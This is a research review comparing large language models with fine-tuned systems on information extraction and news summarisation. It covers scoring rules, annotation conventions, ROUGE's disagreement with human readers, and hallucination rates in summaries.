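Han, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often added articles, adjectives or dates to the phrases they extracted, returning "2021 PGA Europro Tour" where the annotators had marked "PGA Europro Tour". The researchers rescored GPT-4's zero-shot output with a more lenient rule, which accepted an extracted phrase if either it or the marked phrase contained the other and their similarity was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

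| Task for GPT-4 | Exact F1 | Lenient F1 | Best fine-tuned system, exact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news (CoNLL-2003) | 72.3 | 74.3 | 94.6 |
| Names that can contain other names (ACE05) | 24.7 | 33.5 | 87.5 |
| Relation triples (CoNLL04) | 26.5 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| Event arguments (ACE05) | 29.4 | 41.2 | 73.5 |
| Opinion words in laptop reviews | 56.6 | 73.1 | 82.2 |

On CoNLL-2003, the standard test for finding names in English text, the lenient rule closed only 2 points of the 22-point gap between GPT-4 and the best fine-tuned system. The rule helped much more with opinion words, where it is less obvious which words belong to the phrase.

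The rule is also too generous in places. If the annotators marked "not handle" and a model returned "handle", the similarity would be 0.75 and the answer would count as correct, although it reverses the reviewer's opinion. *NER-D* (Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 0.90 on a word-based measure. Even under a generous rule, most of the gap on names, relations and events remains, so other errors must matter more.

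Exact matching is also complicated for models that write text, because some scoring programs need the position of each name and these models usually return only the words. *PrionNER* (2026), a paper on a collection of prion disease texts, describes an extra step that finds each phrase from GPT-5.4 in the source text before scoring.

### Scores fall as the model has more to find

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities*, ran ChatGPT on 14 datasets and compared it with fine-tuned models. Their results show a steep decline from tasks where the names are already marked to tasks where the model has to find everything itself:

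| What the model has to do | Dataset | Fine-tuned BERT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the type of a marked name | BBN | 80.3 | 85.6 |
| Find names and give their types | CoNLL-2003 | 92.8 | 67.2 |
| Give the relation between two marked names | SemEval-2010 | 89.1 | 42.5 |
| Find names and the relations between them | ACE05-R | 63.7 | 4.5 |
| Find event triggers and their types | ACE05-E | 71.8 | 17.1 |
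| Find events and their arguments | ACE05-E | 51.0 | 7.3 |

ChatGPT beat BERT on the first task. Han and colleagues found a similar result in product reviews. GPT-3.5 matched or beat the best fine-tuned systems on some datasets when the prompt named the product feature and asked only whether the opinion of it was positive, neutral or negative.

The decline is partly because a triple contains two names, and an error in either makes the triple wrong. On ACE05-R, ChatGPT's F1 for names alone was 40.5. If that is roughly the chance of getting a name right, both names in a pair would be right about 16% of the time. Its F1 for relations was 4.5, so errors in the names do not explain the whole decline.

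ChatGPT's stated confidence helped somewhat to identify its correct answers. Li and colleagues had it state its confidence in each prediction, and on six of seven tasks the average was higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. For names on CoNLL-2003, for example, the averages were 0.864 and 0.785. The exception was ACE05-R, where ChatGPT had to find both the names and the relations. Its confidence there averaged 0.760 for correct relations and 0.764 for incorrect ones.

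Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *InstructUIE*, found a similar contrast between names and relations, and a large one between davinci and gpt-3.5-turbo. All their tests were zero-shot with exact matching:

| Dataset | What the model extracts | davinci | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Movie | Names and other items | 0.84 | 41.00 |
| MIT Restaurant | Names and other items | 2.94 | 37.76 |
| CrossNER, AI | Names | 2.97 | 54.40 |
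| CrossNER, literature | Names | 9.87 | 54.07 |
| CrossNER, music | Names | 13.83 | 61.24 |
| CrossNER, politics | Names | 18.42 | 59.12 |
| CrossNER, science | Names | 10.04 | 63.00 |
| FewRel | Relations | 0.00 | 9.96 |
| Wiki-ZSL | Relations | 0.00 | 13.14 |

InstructUIE is an 11-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on extraction instructions, leaving out the test datasets for this comparison. It still scored below ChatGPT overall at extracting names, but reached 39.6 on FewRel and 35.2 on Wiki-ZSL. Training on other relation datasets therefore seems to help a good deal with new ones.

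Davinci's zeros do not prove that it could not recognise a relation, because an answer in the wrong format scores zero here whatever it contains. Ye and colleagues had trouble getting any usable answer from davinci without a closing cue in the prompt. Davinci did far better on medical names when its prompts contained examples (see the biomedical tests below).

### Breaking the task into smaller questions

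If the difficulty lies in doing everything at once, smaller questions should help. Wei, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *ChatIE*, tested this by turning extraction into a conversation with ChatGPT in two stages:

1. The first question lists the possible types of name, relation or event and asks which of them occur in the sentence. Types that do not occur drop out.
2. Follow-up questions take the remaining types one at a time. For a relation, the model lists the pairs of names that it connects. Complicated facts need further questions that build on earlier answers.

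In a sentence about the salaries of four Google executives, for instance, the first stage picked out the relation between a person and a company, and the second listed all four executives with Google. Wei and colleagues ran their tests on the ChatGPT of early February 2023 and again on the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The table gives F1:

| Dataset | Task | February, one prompt | February, two stages | March, one prompt | March, two stages |
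|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuIE2.0 (Chinese) | Relations | 10.7 | 70.9 | 9.7 | 50.3 |
| NYT11-HRL (English) | Relations | 7.4 | 37.5 | 6.6 | 20.5 |
| MSRA (Chinese) | Names | 53.7 | 55.8 | 45.5 | 56.3 |
| conllpp (English) | Names | 49.8 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 65.0 |
| DuEE1.0 (Chinese) | Events | 68.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| ACE05 (English) | Events | 13.2 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 15.2 |

The average gain for the February model was 16.65 points, but nine tenths of it came from the two relation datasets. On the other four, the gain was between 1 and 3.3 points. It makes sense that the relation datasets gained most, since the model has to answer a single prompt by searching for many kinds of relation and two names for each.

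ChatGPT's scores on the two event datasets, 72.0 on DuEE1.0 and 14.3 on ACE05, differ so much partly because of how they are calculated. DuEE1.0 is scored word by word, so a partly right argument earns some credit, while ACE05 requires the whole argument. The gap is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT handles events better in Chinese than in English.

Wei and colleagues also stressed that ChatIE beat models trained on the full labelled data for DuIE2.0 and DuEE1.0. On DuIE2.0 it won by 0.4 points, but with the March model it fell 20 points behind. On DuEE1.0 the trained model was probably a weak baseline, since even the single prompt beat it by 22 points with the February version. The best supervised systems they listed scored about 82 on DuIE2.0 and about 85 on DuEE1.0.

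In *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) tried more elaborate prompts for finding names. They asked gpt-3.5-turbo for one type of name at a time, such as persons and then places, and kept the earlier answers in the conversation. They then tried two ways of adding grammar. In one, they added a hint to analyse the sentence's structure before looking for names. In the other, they analysed the sentence with a separate program called a parser and included the result in the prompt.

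The table shows F1 for the versions whose instruction began with a hint about parts of speech, such as noun and verb.

| Dataset | One prompt | One type at a time | Plus hint | Plus parser's tags | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPlantFlat (Chinese) | 27.9 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 68.5 |
| PowerPlantNested (Chinese) | 20.4 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 31.0 | 70.4 |
| Weibo (Chinese) | 30.1 | 34.0 | 32.7 | 35.1 | 72.8 |
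| MSRA (Chinese) | 45.5 | 48.6 | 46.9 | 52.0 | 96.7 |
| OntoNotes 4 (Chinese) | 33.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 84.5 |
| ACE05 (English) | 28.1 | 34.4 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 90.9 |
| ACE04 (English) | 20.1 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 90.3 |

Asking for one type at a time helped on every dataset, and most on the two collections of technical reports from nuclear power plants. The hint "Think about the grammar" gave the model no new information and did almost nothing, lowering five of the seven scores slightly. The parser's tags helped a little. Another kind of parser output, the division of the text into words, added between 1.8 and 5.1 points on the Chinese datasets. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so this gave the model information about where a name might end.

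None of these methods brought ChatGPT close to the fine-tuned systems at extracting names. The wording of the question can matter much more for extracting relations. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) cites a method called SumAsk, which also recasts relation extraction as question answering and which let zero-shot ChatGPT rival supervised baselines on the TACRED dataset. Li and colleagues had measured ChatGPT at 20.3 on that dataset, against 72.7 for BERT.

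### What the models got wrong

Error counts might be expected to reveal one main weakness in finding names, but three studies found three different ones.

- On conllpp, Wei and colleagues found that 56% of the errors were names that ChatGPT had missed, such as "Syrians", which the annotators had marked as miscellaneous.
- On OntoNotes 4, Xie and colleagues found the reverse. Of 585 errors with the single prompt, 334 were phrases that overlapped with no marked name at all, and only 23 were names that the model had missed altogether.
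- On CoNLL-2003, Han and colleagues found that about 55% of GPT-4's errors concerned the type. (A name with the wrong type counts twice, once as a missing answer and once as a wrong one.)

The datasets, prompts and models all differed, so any of them could be the cause. On OntoNotes 4, asking for one entity type at a time made the model more selective but no better at telling the types apart. The number of phrases that matched nothing fell from 334 to 220, but missed names rose from 23 to 41 and wrong types from 141 to 150.

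Boundary errors were a small share in English, at 2.4% on conllpp. This fits GPT-4's small gain on CoNLL-2003 under lenient matching.

In relation extraction, Han and colleagues counted no boundary errors among GPT-4's triples on CoNLL04, although lenient matching raised its score by 8 points. They probably counted a triple with a slightly wrong name as one missing triple and one extra triple. If so, their shares of 53% missing and 34% unannotated phrases overstate how often GPT-4 was completely wrong.

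### Medical text and two opposite verdicts

Two studies of GPT-3 on medical text reached opposite conclusions. *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues, 2022) advised researchers to fine-tune a small model instead. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or beat strong baselines. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues noticed the contradiction and called for more work to explain it. Differences between the two set-ups explain much of the contradiction.

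Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the original davinci, which had no instruction tuning. Agrawal and colleagues used text-davinci-002 for most tasks and a related editing model for one.

The comparison was also set up differently. The unfavourable study gave the small models and davinci the same 100 labelled examples from each dataset. The small models trained on these examples, while each davinci prompt included up to ten of those most similar to the test text. PubMedBERT, a small model pre-trained on biomedical articles, averaged 68.2 F1 at extracting names, against 51.5 for davinci. For relations, the best small model averaged 47.4 and davinci 36.0.

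The favourable study mostly compared GPT-3 with systems that had no training on the test collection. For drug names, the comparison system was ScispaCy, a ready-made tool for biomedical text. For dosages and other prescription details, it was a PubMedBERT model trained on ten notes from a different collection. GPT-3 expanded 86% of abbreviations correctly with no examples, compared with 71% for the best specialised zero-shot system, but always choosing the most common expansion would have got 79% right.

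Sentences with nothing to extract also lowered davinci's scores. About half the sentences in one of the biomedical datasets mention no disease. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues removed them, davinci's recall rose from 35.0 to 59.3 and its F1 from 43.6 to 59.8. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model's F1 rose only from 67.7 to 70.4, so the gap in F1 shrank from 24 points to 11. The examples of empty sentences in the prompts had apparently made davinci answer too often that there was nothing to find.

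This problem rarely arose in the clinical test, because its 105 medication snippets contained 340 medications. But Agrawal and colleagues noticed a related fault in text-davinci-002 while designing prompts. When they asked for discontinued drugs in a note that mentioned only active ones, the model usually listed the active ones.

The scoring rule can reverse the verdict on its own, and one of the clinical experiments shows it directly. The task was to find the treatments in abstracts of medical trials:

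| System | Word-by-word F1 | Trials with all treatment groups right |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT, trained on 4,800 abstracts | 0.69 | 7 of 20 |
| text-davinci-002, zero-shot | 0.61 | 17 of 20 |

The fine-tuned model, PubMedBERT, scored higher than GPT-3 when the output was compared word by word. It had learned whether to mark a dosing schedule, or both a drug's full name and its abbreviation. But GPT-3 did far better at identifying which treatments a trial compared, which is the purpose of the task, even though Agrawal and colleagues assumed PubMedBERT had perfect help in splitting up its phrases. The sample was only twenty abstracts, but GPT-3 alone was right on ten of them and PubMedBERT alone on none, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

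### Are unfamiliar annotation rules to blame?

The results on trial abstracts suggest that zero-shot models in general may interpret the text well enough but lose points because their prompts don't include the annotation rules. Much of the evidence on extracting names supports this.

*DE-NER* (2026) reports GPT-3.5-Turbo's zero-shot F1 on CoNLL-2003 as 91.2 for persons, 72.1 for locations, 58.9 for organisations and 21.2 for "miscellaneous". Most people agree on what a person's name is, but the word "miscellaneous" doesn't indicate that the category covers nationalities and sports tournaments. In one conllpp sentence about a football match, ChatGPT labelled China a geopolitical entity where the annotators had chosen location, which is a mismatch in labels rather than a misreading of the sentence.

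Li and colleagues tested the point more directly. They asked ChatGPT for answers without giving it the dataset's list of labels, and three experts voted on whether each answer was reasonable. The table compares this with accuracy against the official labels, on samples of about 200 items per dataset:

| Task | Matches official label (%) | Experts find it reasonable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of a marked name (BBN) | 86.8 | 97.2 |
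| Finding names (CoNLL-2003) | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Relation between marked names (SemEval-2010) | 43.3 | 84.3 |
| Event arguments (ACE05-E) | 17.3 | 65.3 |
| Event triggers (ACE05-E) | 12.4 | 42.6 |
| Full event extraction (ACE05-E) | 4.9 | 28.8 |
| Full relation extraction (ACE05-R) | 14.9 | 23.9 |

The experts accepted nearly all the names the model extracted. The 24-point increase is best seen as an upper limit on the effect of the rules, because "reasonable" is a weaker standard than "correct", and a vote of this kind does not necessarily penalise the model for leaving out a name.

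Unfamiliar labelling rules cannot be the main reason ChatGPT does poorly at full relation and event extraction. Even when sympathetic judges assessed its answers without requiring them to match official labels, less than 30% were reasonable.

Han and colleagues found another failure that is hard to attribute to the rules. Most relations have a direction. For example, Steve Jobs was born in San Francisco, but the reverse is not true. When they swapped the two names in the question, the right answer became "no relation". GPT-3.5 changed its answer accordingly in only 28% of cases on CoNLL04, 13% on NYT-multi and 18% on SemEval-2010. GPT-4 did so in 85%, 46% and 49%. In some of the failures, the model may have taken the question to be about the pair in either order. Even so, a user who wanted to know which company bought which would get unreliable answers.

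*Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) reports that ChatGPT followed instructions, including the instruction to use only the listed labels, in 83% to 89% of answers, and concludes that invented labels do not explain why it scored below fine-tuned models. That conclusion is fair, but a model can use only the listed labels and still draw the line between them differently from the annotators, which the instruction-following rate does not measure.

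### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models are better at finding names from an instruction alone. *DiZiNER* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports that GPT-5 mini averages 69.3 on the five CrossNER subjects, compared with 58.9 for ChatGPT in an earlier study. The gain is clear but much smaller than the progress on exam questions over the same years.

Kim and Yoon also tried to write better rules without any human labels. Eight open models marked the same 25 texts, GPT-5 mini rewrote the instructions based on their disagreements, and the cycle ran up to five times. The best previous zero-shot results trailed fine-tuned systems by an average of 32.0 points, and their method reduced this gap to 20.9. Clearer instructions evidently close some of the gap, although voting among several models and picking the best of them may account for part of the gain. The rewritten rules can only settle disagreements between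 models, so they cannot reveal an arbitrary choice that the human annotators made.

A few solved examples can reveal such choices. On legal texts, *IntLawNER* (2026) measured GPT-5.5 at 82.7 with no examples and 86.1 with five. Sonnet 4.6 gained 14.8 points and rose from near the bottom of the table to second place. The paper attributes these gains to the examples showing where names begin and end, rather than supplying a missing ability. This is plausible, since five examples are very few to learn a new skill from.

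Fine-tuning still gives much better results when labelled data exist. Brinner and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 mini with small open models on 13 German datasets. These are some of the exact-match F1 scores:

| Dataset | GPT-5.4 mini, zero-shot | Qwen3.5-9B, zero-shot | Qwen3.5-9B, five examples | Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (NoSta-D) | 63.7 | 57.8 | 63.4 | 88.2 |
| Swiss archives | 76.6 | 68.4 | 72.5 | 88.8 |
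| Agriculture | 44.1 | 58.2 | 69.2 | 85.7 |
| Court decisions | 23.9 | 21.7 | 42.7 | 40.1 |
| Public services | 16.8 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 35.3 |

GPT-5.4 mini averaged 50.4 over all 13 datasets, and the open model Gemma 4 12B averaged 50.7. GPT-5.4 mini is a cheap model, so OpenAI's strongest models may well do better. But on the agriculture dataset, fine-tuning on only 581 sentences put a 9-billion-parameter model more than 40 points ahead of GPT-5.4 mini. For relation extraction, *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* likewise reports that fine-tuned models with under a billion parameters rival the zero-shot performance of the strongest general models.

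The results on the two legal datasets at the bottom of the table are harder to explain by missing rules. The labels in the public-services dataset include conditions, deadlines and the legal basis for an action. The best of the three open models reached only 36.9 after training on all 10,718 of the dataset's training sentences. Either the labels are inconsistent or the task is hard even for a model trained on thousands of examples of the rules.

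## Summarisation, judged by readers and by word overlap

Exam questions and name-tagging tasks have answer keys, even if debatable ones, but an article can have several good summaries that differ in wording and choice of facts. Researchers had long dealt with this by using ROUGE to measure each summary's word overlap with a single reference. Readers preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of the best fine-tuned system, although their ROUGE scores were far lower.

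### Readers chose the GPT-3 summaries

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared text-davinci-002 with two other models, BRIO and T0. BRIO was a fine-tuned model with the best published scores on two standard news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum (BBC articles). T0 was a smaller model trained on a collection of academic tasks that included both datasets. text-davinci-002 received only the article and a request to summarise it in three sentences for CNN or one for the BBC. It kept to the requested length 98% of the time.

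text-davinci-002 might have seen the standard test articles in training, so Goyal and colleagues collected 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, all from March to June 2022. Three annotators read each article with its three summaries and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. They had no definition of a good summary to work from. Goyal and colleagues simply asked which summaries they would like to see when browsing the web.

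The table shows the percentage of articles on which most of the annotators picked each system:

| System | CNN, best | CNN, worst | BBC, best | BBC, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 58 | 9 | 57 | 15 |
| BRIO | 36 | 24 | 20 | 56 |
| T0 | 8 | 67 | 30 | 29 |

Both leads are far too large to be luck, but the CNN comparison is fairer. XSum removes the first sentence of each BBC article and uses it as the reference summary, so the BBC version of BRIO had never trained on a complete article. It produced obviously bad summaries for about 30% of the BBC articles, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". Goyal and colleagues replaced these by hand, in some cases by running BRIO again without the article's first sentence, which often led to factual errors. Annotators who ranked BRIO last often said its summary contained wrong or misleading information.

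The three annotators often disagreed. They unanimously chose text-davinci-002 on fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one of them chose the runner-up on more than 60%.

### Why ROUGE disagreed

Goyal and colleagues also ran the systems on 500 test articles from each of four standard datasets and computed ROUGE-L. They noticed no difference in quality between text-davinci-002's summaries of these articles and its summaries of the different articles that the annotators had read.

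| Dataset | text-davinci-002 | T0 | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 24.7 | 28.5 | 31.4 |
| DailyMail | 28.1 | 34.0 | 39.2 |
| XSum | 20.6 | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| Newsroom | 22.2 | 21.4 | 35.7 |

Text-davinci-002 scores about 7 ROUGE points below the best fine-tuned model on CNN and 20 points below on XSum. Researchers already distrusted small differences in ROUGE, but they took a gap of 5 points or more as a sign that readers would see a difference too. Text-davinci-002 even scored lower than a program that copies an article's first three sentences, based on the scores earlier papers had reported for that program.

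This is because the references were taken from news sites, not written as summaries for these tests. The CNN/DailyMail references are the bullet points that the websites printed beside each article, and the XSum references are the opening sentences of BBC stories. The fine-tuned models had been trained to imitate these references, whereas text-davinci-002 was told only how many sentences to write.

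T0's scores support this explanation. T0 outscored text-davinci-002 on the three datasets it was trained on and scored lower on Newsroom, the only one it wasn't. Since readers ranked T0 last on CNN, its higher ROUGE score there must reflect training on similar reference summaries rather than better summaries.

One of the BBC articles shows how a good summary can lose points for word overlap. Its first sentence reports that a shared education campus in Omagh faces another delay, and its second gives the new opening date, September 2026. text-davinci-002 included both the delay and the date in its summary. If the first sentence were the reference, as in XSum, the words about the date would match almost nothing in it and lower the summary's precision, although most readers would probably want to know the date.

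Goyal and colleagues also tried seven programs that compare a summary with the article itself instead of a reference summary, and none reliably reproduced the readers' ranking. Four of the five that check facts scored text-davinci-002 below BRIO on CNN, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found a factual error when they read text-davinci-002's summaries. Some of these programs had been trained to treat reference summaries as examples of accuracy, and others had been developed only on the typical mistakes of fine-tuned models.

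Overlap scores are still used. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), for example, uses similarity to a reference text as a proxy for whether a summary contains invented material.

### Instruction tuning mattered more than size

Goyal and colleagues tested one GPT-3 model, so they could not tell which part of its training had made it good at summarising. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, compared ten language models on 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum. Three annotators judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

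These are some of the ratings for CNN/DailyMail. The GPT-3 models had no examples in the prompt.

| Source of the summary | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 0.29 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, 350 million | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.97 | 4.24 | 4.59 |
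| text-davinci-002 | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| BRIO (fine-tuned) | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 |
| The dataset's own references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |

The smallest instruction-tuned model beat the plain GPT-3 on all three qualities, although the plain model was 500 times as large. That ratio is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues inferred the sizes of the instruction-tuned models from their names in OpenAI's API, but the effect is so large that the conclusion hardly depends on the exact sizes.

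The plain GPT-3's low zero-shot scores seem to reflect mostly a failure to follow the instruction, rather than an inability to summarise. In one case it wrote a summary paragraph and then added an irrelevant question, possibly because the prompt resembled part of a worksheet. When Zhang and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, its faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail rose from 0.76 to 0.99 and its coherence from 2.65 to 3.95.

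Zhang and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback might explain text-davinci-002's success, but OpenAI trained that model without it. Text-davinci-002 also descends from code-davinci-002, so comparing it with davinci does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The two 350-million-parameter models probably give a cleaner comparison. Coherence was 1.92 for the model without instruction tuning and 4.02 for the one with it.

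### Poor references also make poor examples

Annotators rated the CNN/DailyMail references lower than nearly all the systems, and the XSum references did worse still, with only 37% counted as faithful. An XSum reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article, which often contains a name, place or number that the rest of the story doesn't repeat. Zhang and colleagues apparently showed annotators the XSum version of each article, which omits that sentence, so annotators could have judged a reference unfaithful because of true details that the remaining text didn't support.

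Models trained on such pairs learn to add unsupported details. On XSum, annotators rated only 58% of BRIO's summaries faithful, compared with 97% of text-davinci-002's zero-shot summaries. Putting five XSum examples in text-davinci-002's prompt had a similar but smaller effect. Its faithfulness fell to 77%, though its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83.

Zero-shot GPT-3 beat models fine-tuned on bullet points and truncated articles, which weakens the claim that it beats fine-tuning as a method. Both Goyal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues thought a model fine-tuned on a large set of good summaries might do much better, but neither study tested one.

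Better references also make ROUGE more useful. Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well ROUGE-L's ranking of the systems matched the annotators' ranking. Tau is 1 when the two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It was a respectable 0.72 for relevance on CNN/DailyMail but −0.27 for faithfulness on XSum, where higher ROUGE scores went with slightly less faithful summaries. The relationship became much more positive when the researchers replaced the XSum references with summaries commissioned from freelance writers.

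On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L could still rank prompted models against each other, and a model that led by 5 points usually got better ratings. It failed mainly when comparing prompted models with fine-tuned ones. Goyal and colleagues therefore went a little too far in calling the existing metrics "completely ineffective" for GPT-3's summaries.

### Level with freelance writers

The commissioned summaries also allowed a fairer comparison between the model and human writers. Zhang and colleagues hired six freelancers who had written text such as blog posts and product descriptions, and paid them $4 for each summary of about 50 words. They asked text-davinci-002 for only 25 words because it tended to exceed word limits. The writers' summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's averaged 52.0.

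The model copied longer stretches of text from the article than the writers did, averaging 12.1 words compared with 2.1. In a sample of ten pairs of summaries, the model sometimes copied whole sentences, but the writers never did.

Six judges then compared 100 pairs without knowing which summary was whose. Overall, they preferred the writers' summaries and the model's equally often. They thought the writers' summaries contained more information 51.1% of the time.

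The judges hardly agreed with each other, however. Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure of agreement, is

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that random answers would give. The judges scored 0.07 on overall preference but 0.32 when they compared the amount of information, so carelessness alone does not explain the low agreement on preference. Zhang and colleagues found that each judge consistently leaned towards either the writers or the model. One judge, who had also written summaries for the study in their own words, preferred the model's copied phrasing 57% of the time.

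The tie therefore averages opposite tastes and depends on who was on the panel. With 600 verdicts, sampling error would be only about 2 percentage points if the verdicts were independent. But if the result depends mainly on each judge's taste, the effective sample is six people, and six others could easily have favoured one side. The study is still evidence against a large difference in quality, because judges with different tastes would probably have agreed if one side had been clearly better. It supports the claim that the model's summaries of short news are not obviously better or worse than a competent freelancer's, which is weaker than saying that the two are equally good. It does not show how the model compares with professional editors.

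### Do readers just prefer longer summaries?

text-davinci-002's summaries in the study by Goyal and colleagues were on average 9 words longer than those of the runner-up, which raises the suspicion that readers rewarded length.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, give some grounds for it. They analysed human judgements that OpenAI had collected for earlier summarisation models, including 1,254 pairs of CNN/DailyMail summaries. They labelled each summary with properties such as "in the longest quarter" or "no invented facts", using GPT-4 for the labels that required judgement. They then treated the properties like players in a league. When readers preferred one summary, each of its properties won a match against each property of the other, and properties that both summaries shared dropped out. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which they used to work out the strengths *p* of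 the players,

probability that *i* beats *j* = *p*ᵢ ÷ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

For news, the property with the highest strength was being in the longest quarter of summaries (0.0891). Being in the shortest quarter had a strength of 0.0057, so under the model a long summary has a 94% chance of beating a short one. A summary with no invented facts (0.0296) has only an estimated 82% chance of beating one with three or more (0.0063).

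These figures probably exaggerate the appeal of length itself. Longer summaries also tend to cover more of the article, but the model treats length and coverage as separate factors. For Reddit posts, length mattered less, and the most important property was serving the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice.

Length does not seem to explain GPT-3's win. Goyal and colleagues checked whether text-davinci-002 won more votes on articles where its summary was longer by a wider margin. The correlation was 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC, so length differences accounted for at most 3% of the variation in votes. Length may well have hurt T0, though. Its CNN summaries averaged about 40 words, against 68 for text-davinci-002, and annotators often mentioned that T0's were short. Length does not explain the results of the comparison with freelance writers, because the lengths matched.

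### Summaries written to a request

People often want a summary of one aspect of an article rather than the whole. Goyal and colleagues tested a simple version of this by asking for summaries of CNN articles, each focused on one name from the text. For about 70% of 200 article-and-name pairs, most annotators preferred text-davinci-002's summary to the one from CTRLSum, a system fine-tuned for such requests. Broader questions gave mixed results. When asked who was a defendant or under investigation in an article about Donald Trump's handling of classified documents, text-davinci-002 listed Trump, but also the FBI and the Department of Justice.

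In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) tested only summaries written in response to specific requests. They paired BBC articles of 1,000 to 1,200 words with requests such as a bullet-point history of a gold mine or a timeline of one man's experiences in the 1970s. Annotators ranked five summaries for each of 100 requests. In the table, an overall score of 5 would mean that a system always ranked first.

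| Source of the summary | Overall score | Summaries without factual errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 2.34 | 64 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.24 | 71 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2.90 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 3.97 | 86 |
| A model's draft, corrected by a person | 3.87 | 86 |

text-davinci-002, which had done so well on general news summaries, came last, with factual errors in 36% of its summaries. Zhang and colleagues had found unfaithful summaries only 1% to 3% of the time. The requests were harder, since a timeline, for example, needs dates that the article may not give. GPT-4 invented the year 2021 for one event in a timeline about a Ford factory. But the checking was also stricter. Annotators had to mark the exact words that were wrong, and Liu and colleagues then verified every marked passage, many of which were subtle. Some of the increase in errors must come from looking harder.

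Agreement between annotators on overall quality was 0.44 for pairs of summaries, far above the 0.07 in the comparison with freelance writers. Liu and colleagues argue that readers rely on taste when the request is as vague as "summarise this article", whereas a specific request gives them something to check. This makes sense, although their systems also differed more in quality, which makes agreement easier.

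The study also tried replacing the annotators with language models. GPT-4 was the best judge, but its agreement with people was only 0.28. It favoured longer summaries more than people did, and it ranked some Llama 2 models above itself, probably because their summaries were much longer.

### Long and specialist documents

The news studies used articles of a few hundred words. Goyal and colleagues tried one longer CNN article, which they cut into three parts for text-davinci-002 to summarise separately. Each summary was good, but together they repeated the same introduction and left out important points. The model also gave too much weight to the start of each part. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) finds that newer models still favour the beginning of the source, but only slightly. The average similarity between summary and source was 0.83 to 0.86 for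 the beginning and 0.82 to 0.84 for the end.

Current models still make factual errors when summarising harder documents. In late 2025 Vectara, which sells tools for detecting such errors, published results on summaries of more than 7,700 texts of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields including law, medicine and finance. The zero-shot prompt told the models to use only the information in the text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had unsupported content in more than 10% of their summaries, and Gemini 3 Pro in 13.6%. The small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex texts.

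A program called HHEM made these judgements, not people, so its mistakes affect the reported rates. If it wrongly flagged 5% of accurate summaries, a perfect model would appear to have a 5% error rate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's own researchers, reports that automatic detectors still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. On *FaithBench* (2024), a set of deliberately difficult, human-checked summaries, detectors were right only about half the time. The trend with length and complexity is therefore more believable than the exact percentages, though detectors may also make more mistakes on difficult texts.

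Checking sentence by sentence does not remove the problem. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares models' verdicts with a human annotator's on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The best model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset. The summaries average about five sentences, so if the errors are independent, the model would misjudge at least one sentence in roughly 40% to 53% of summaries.

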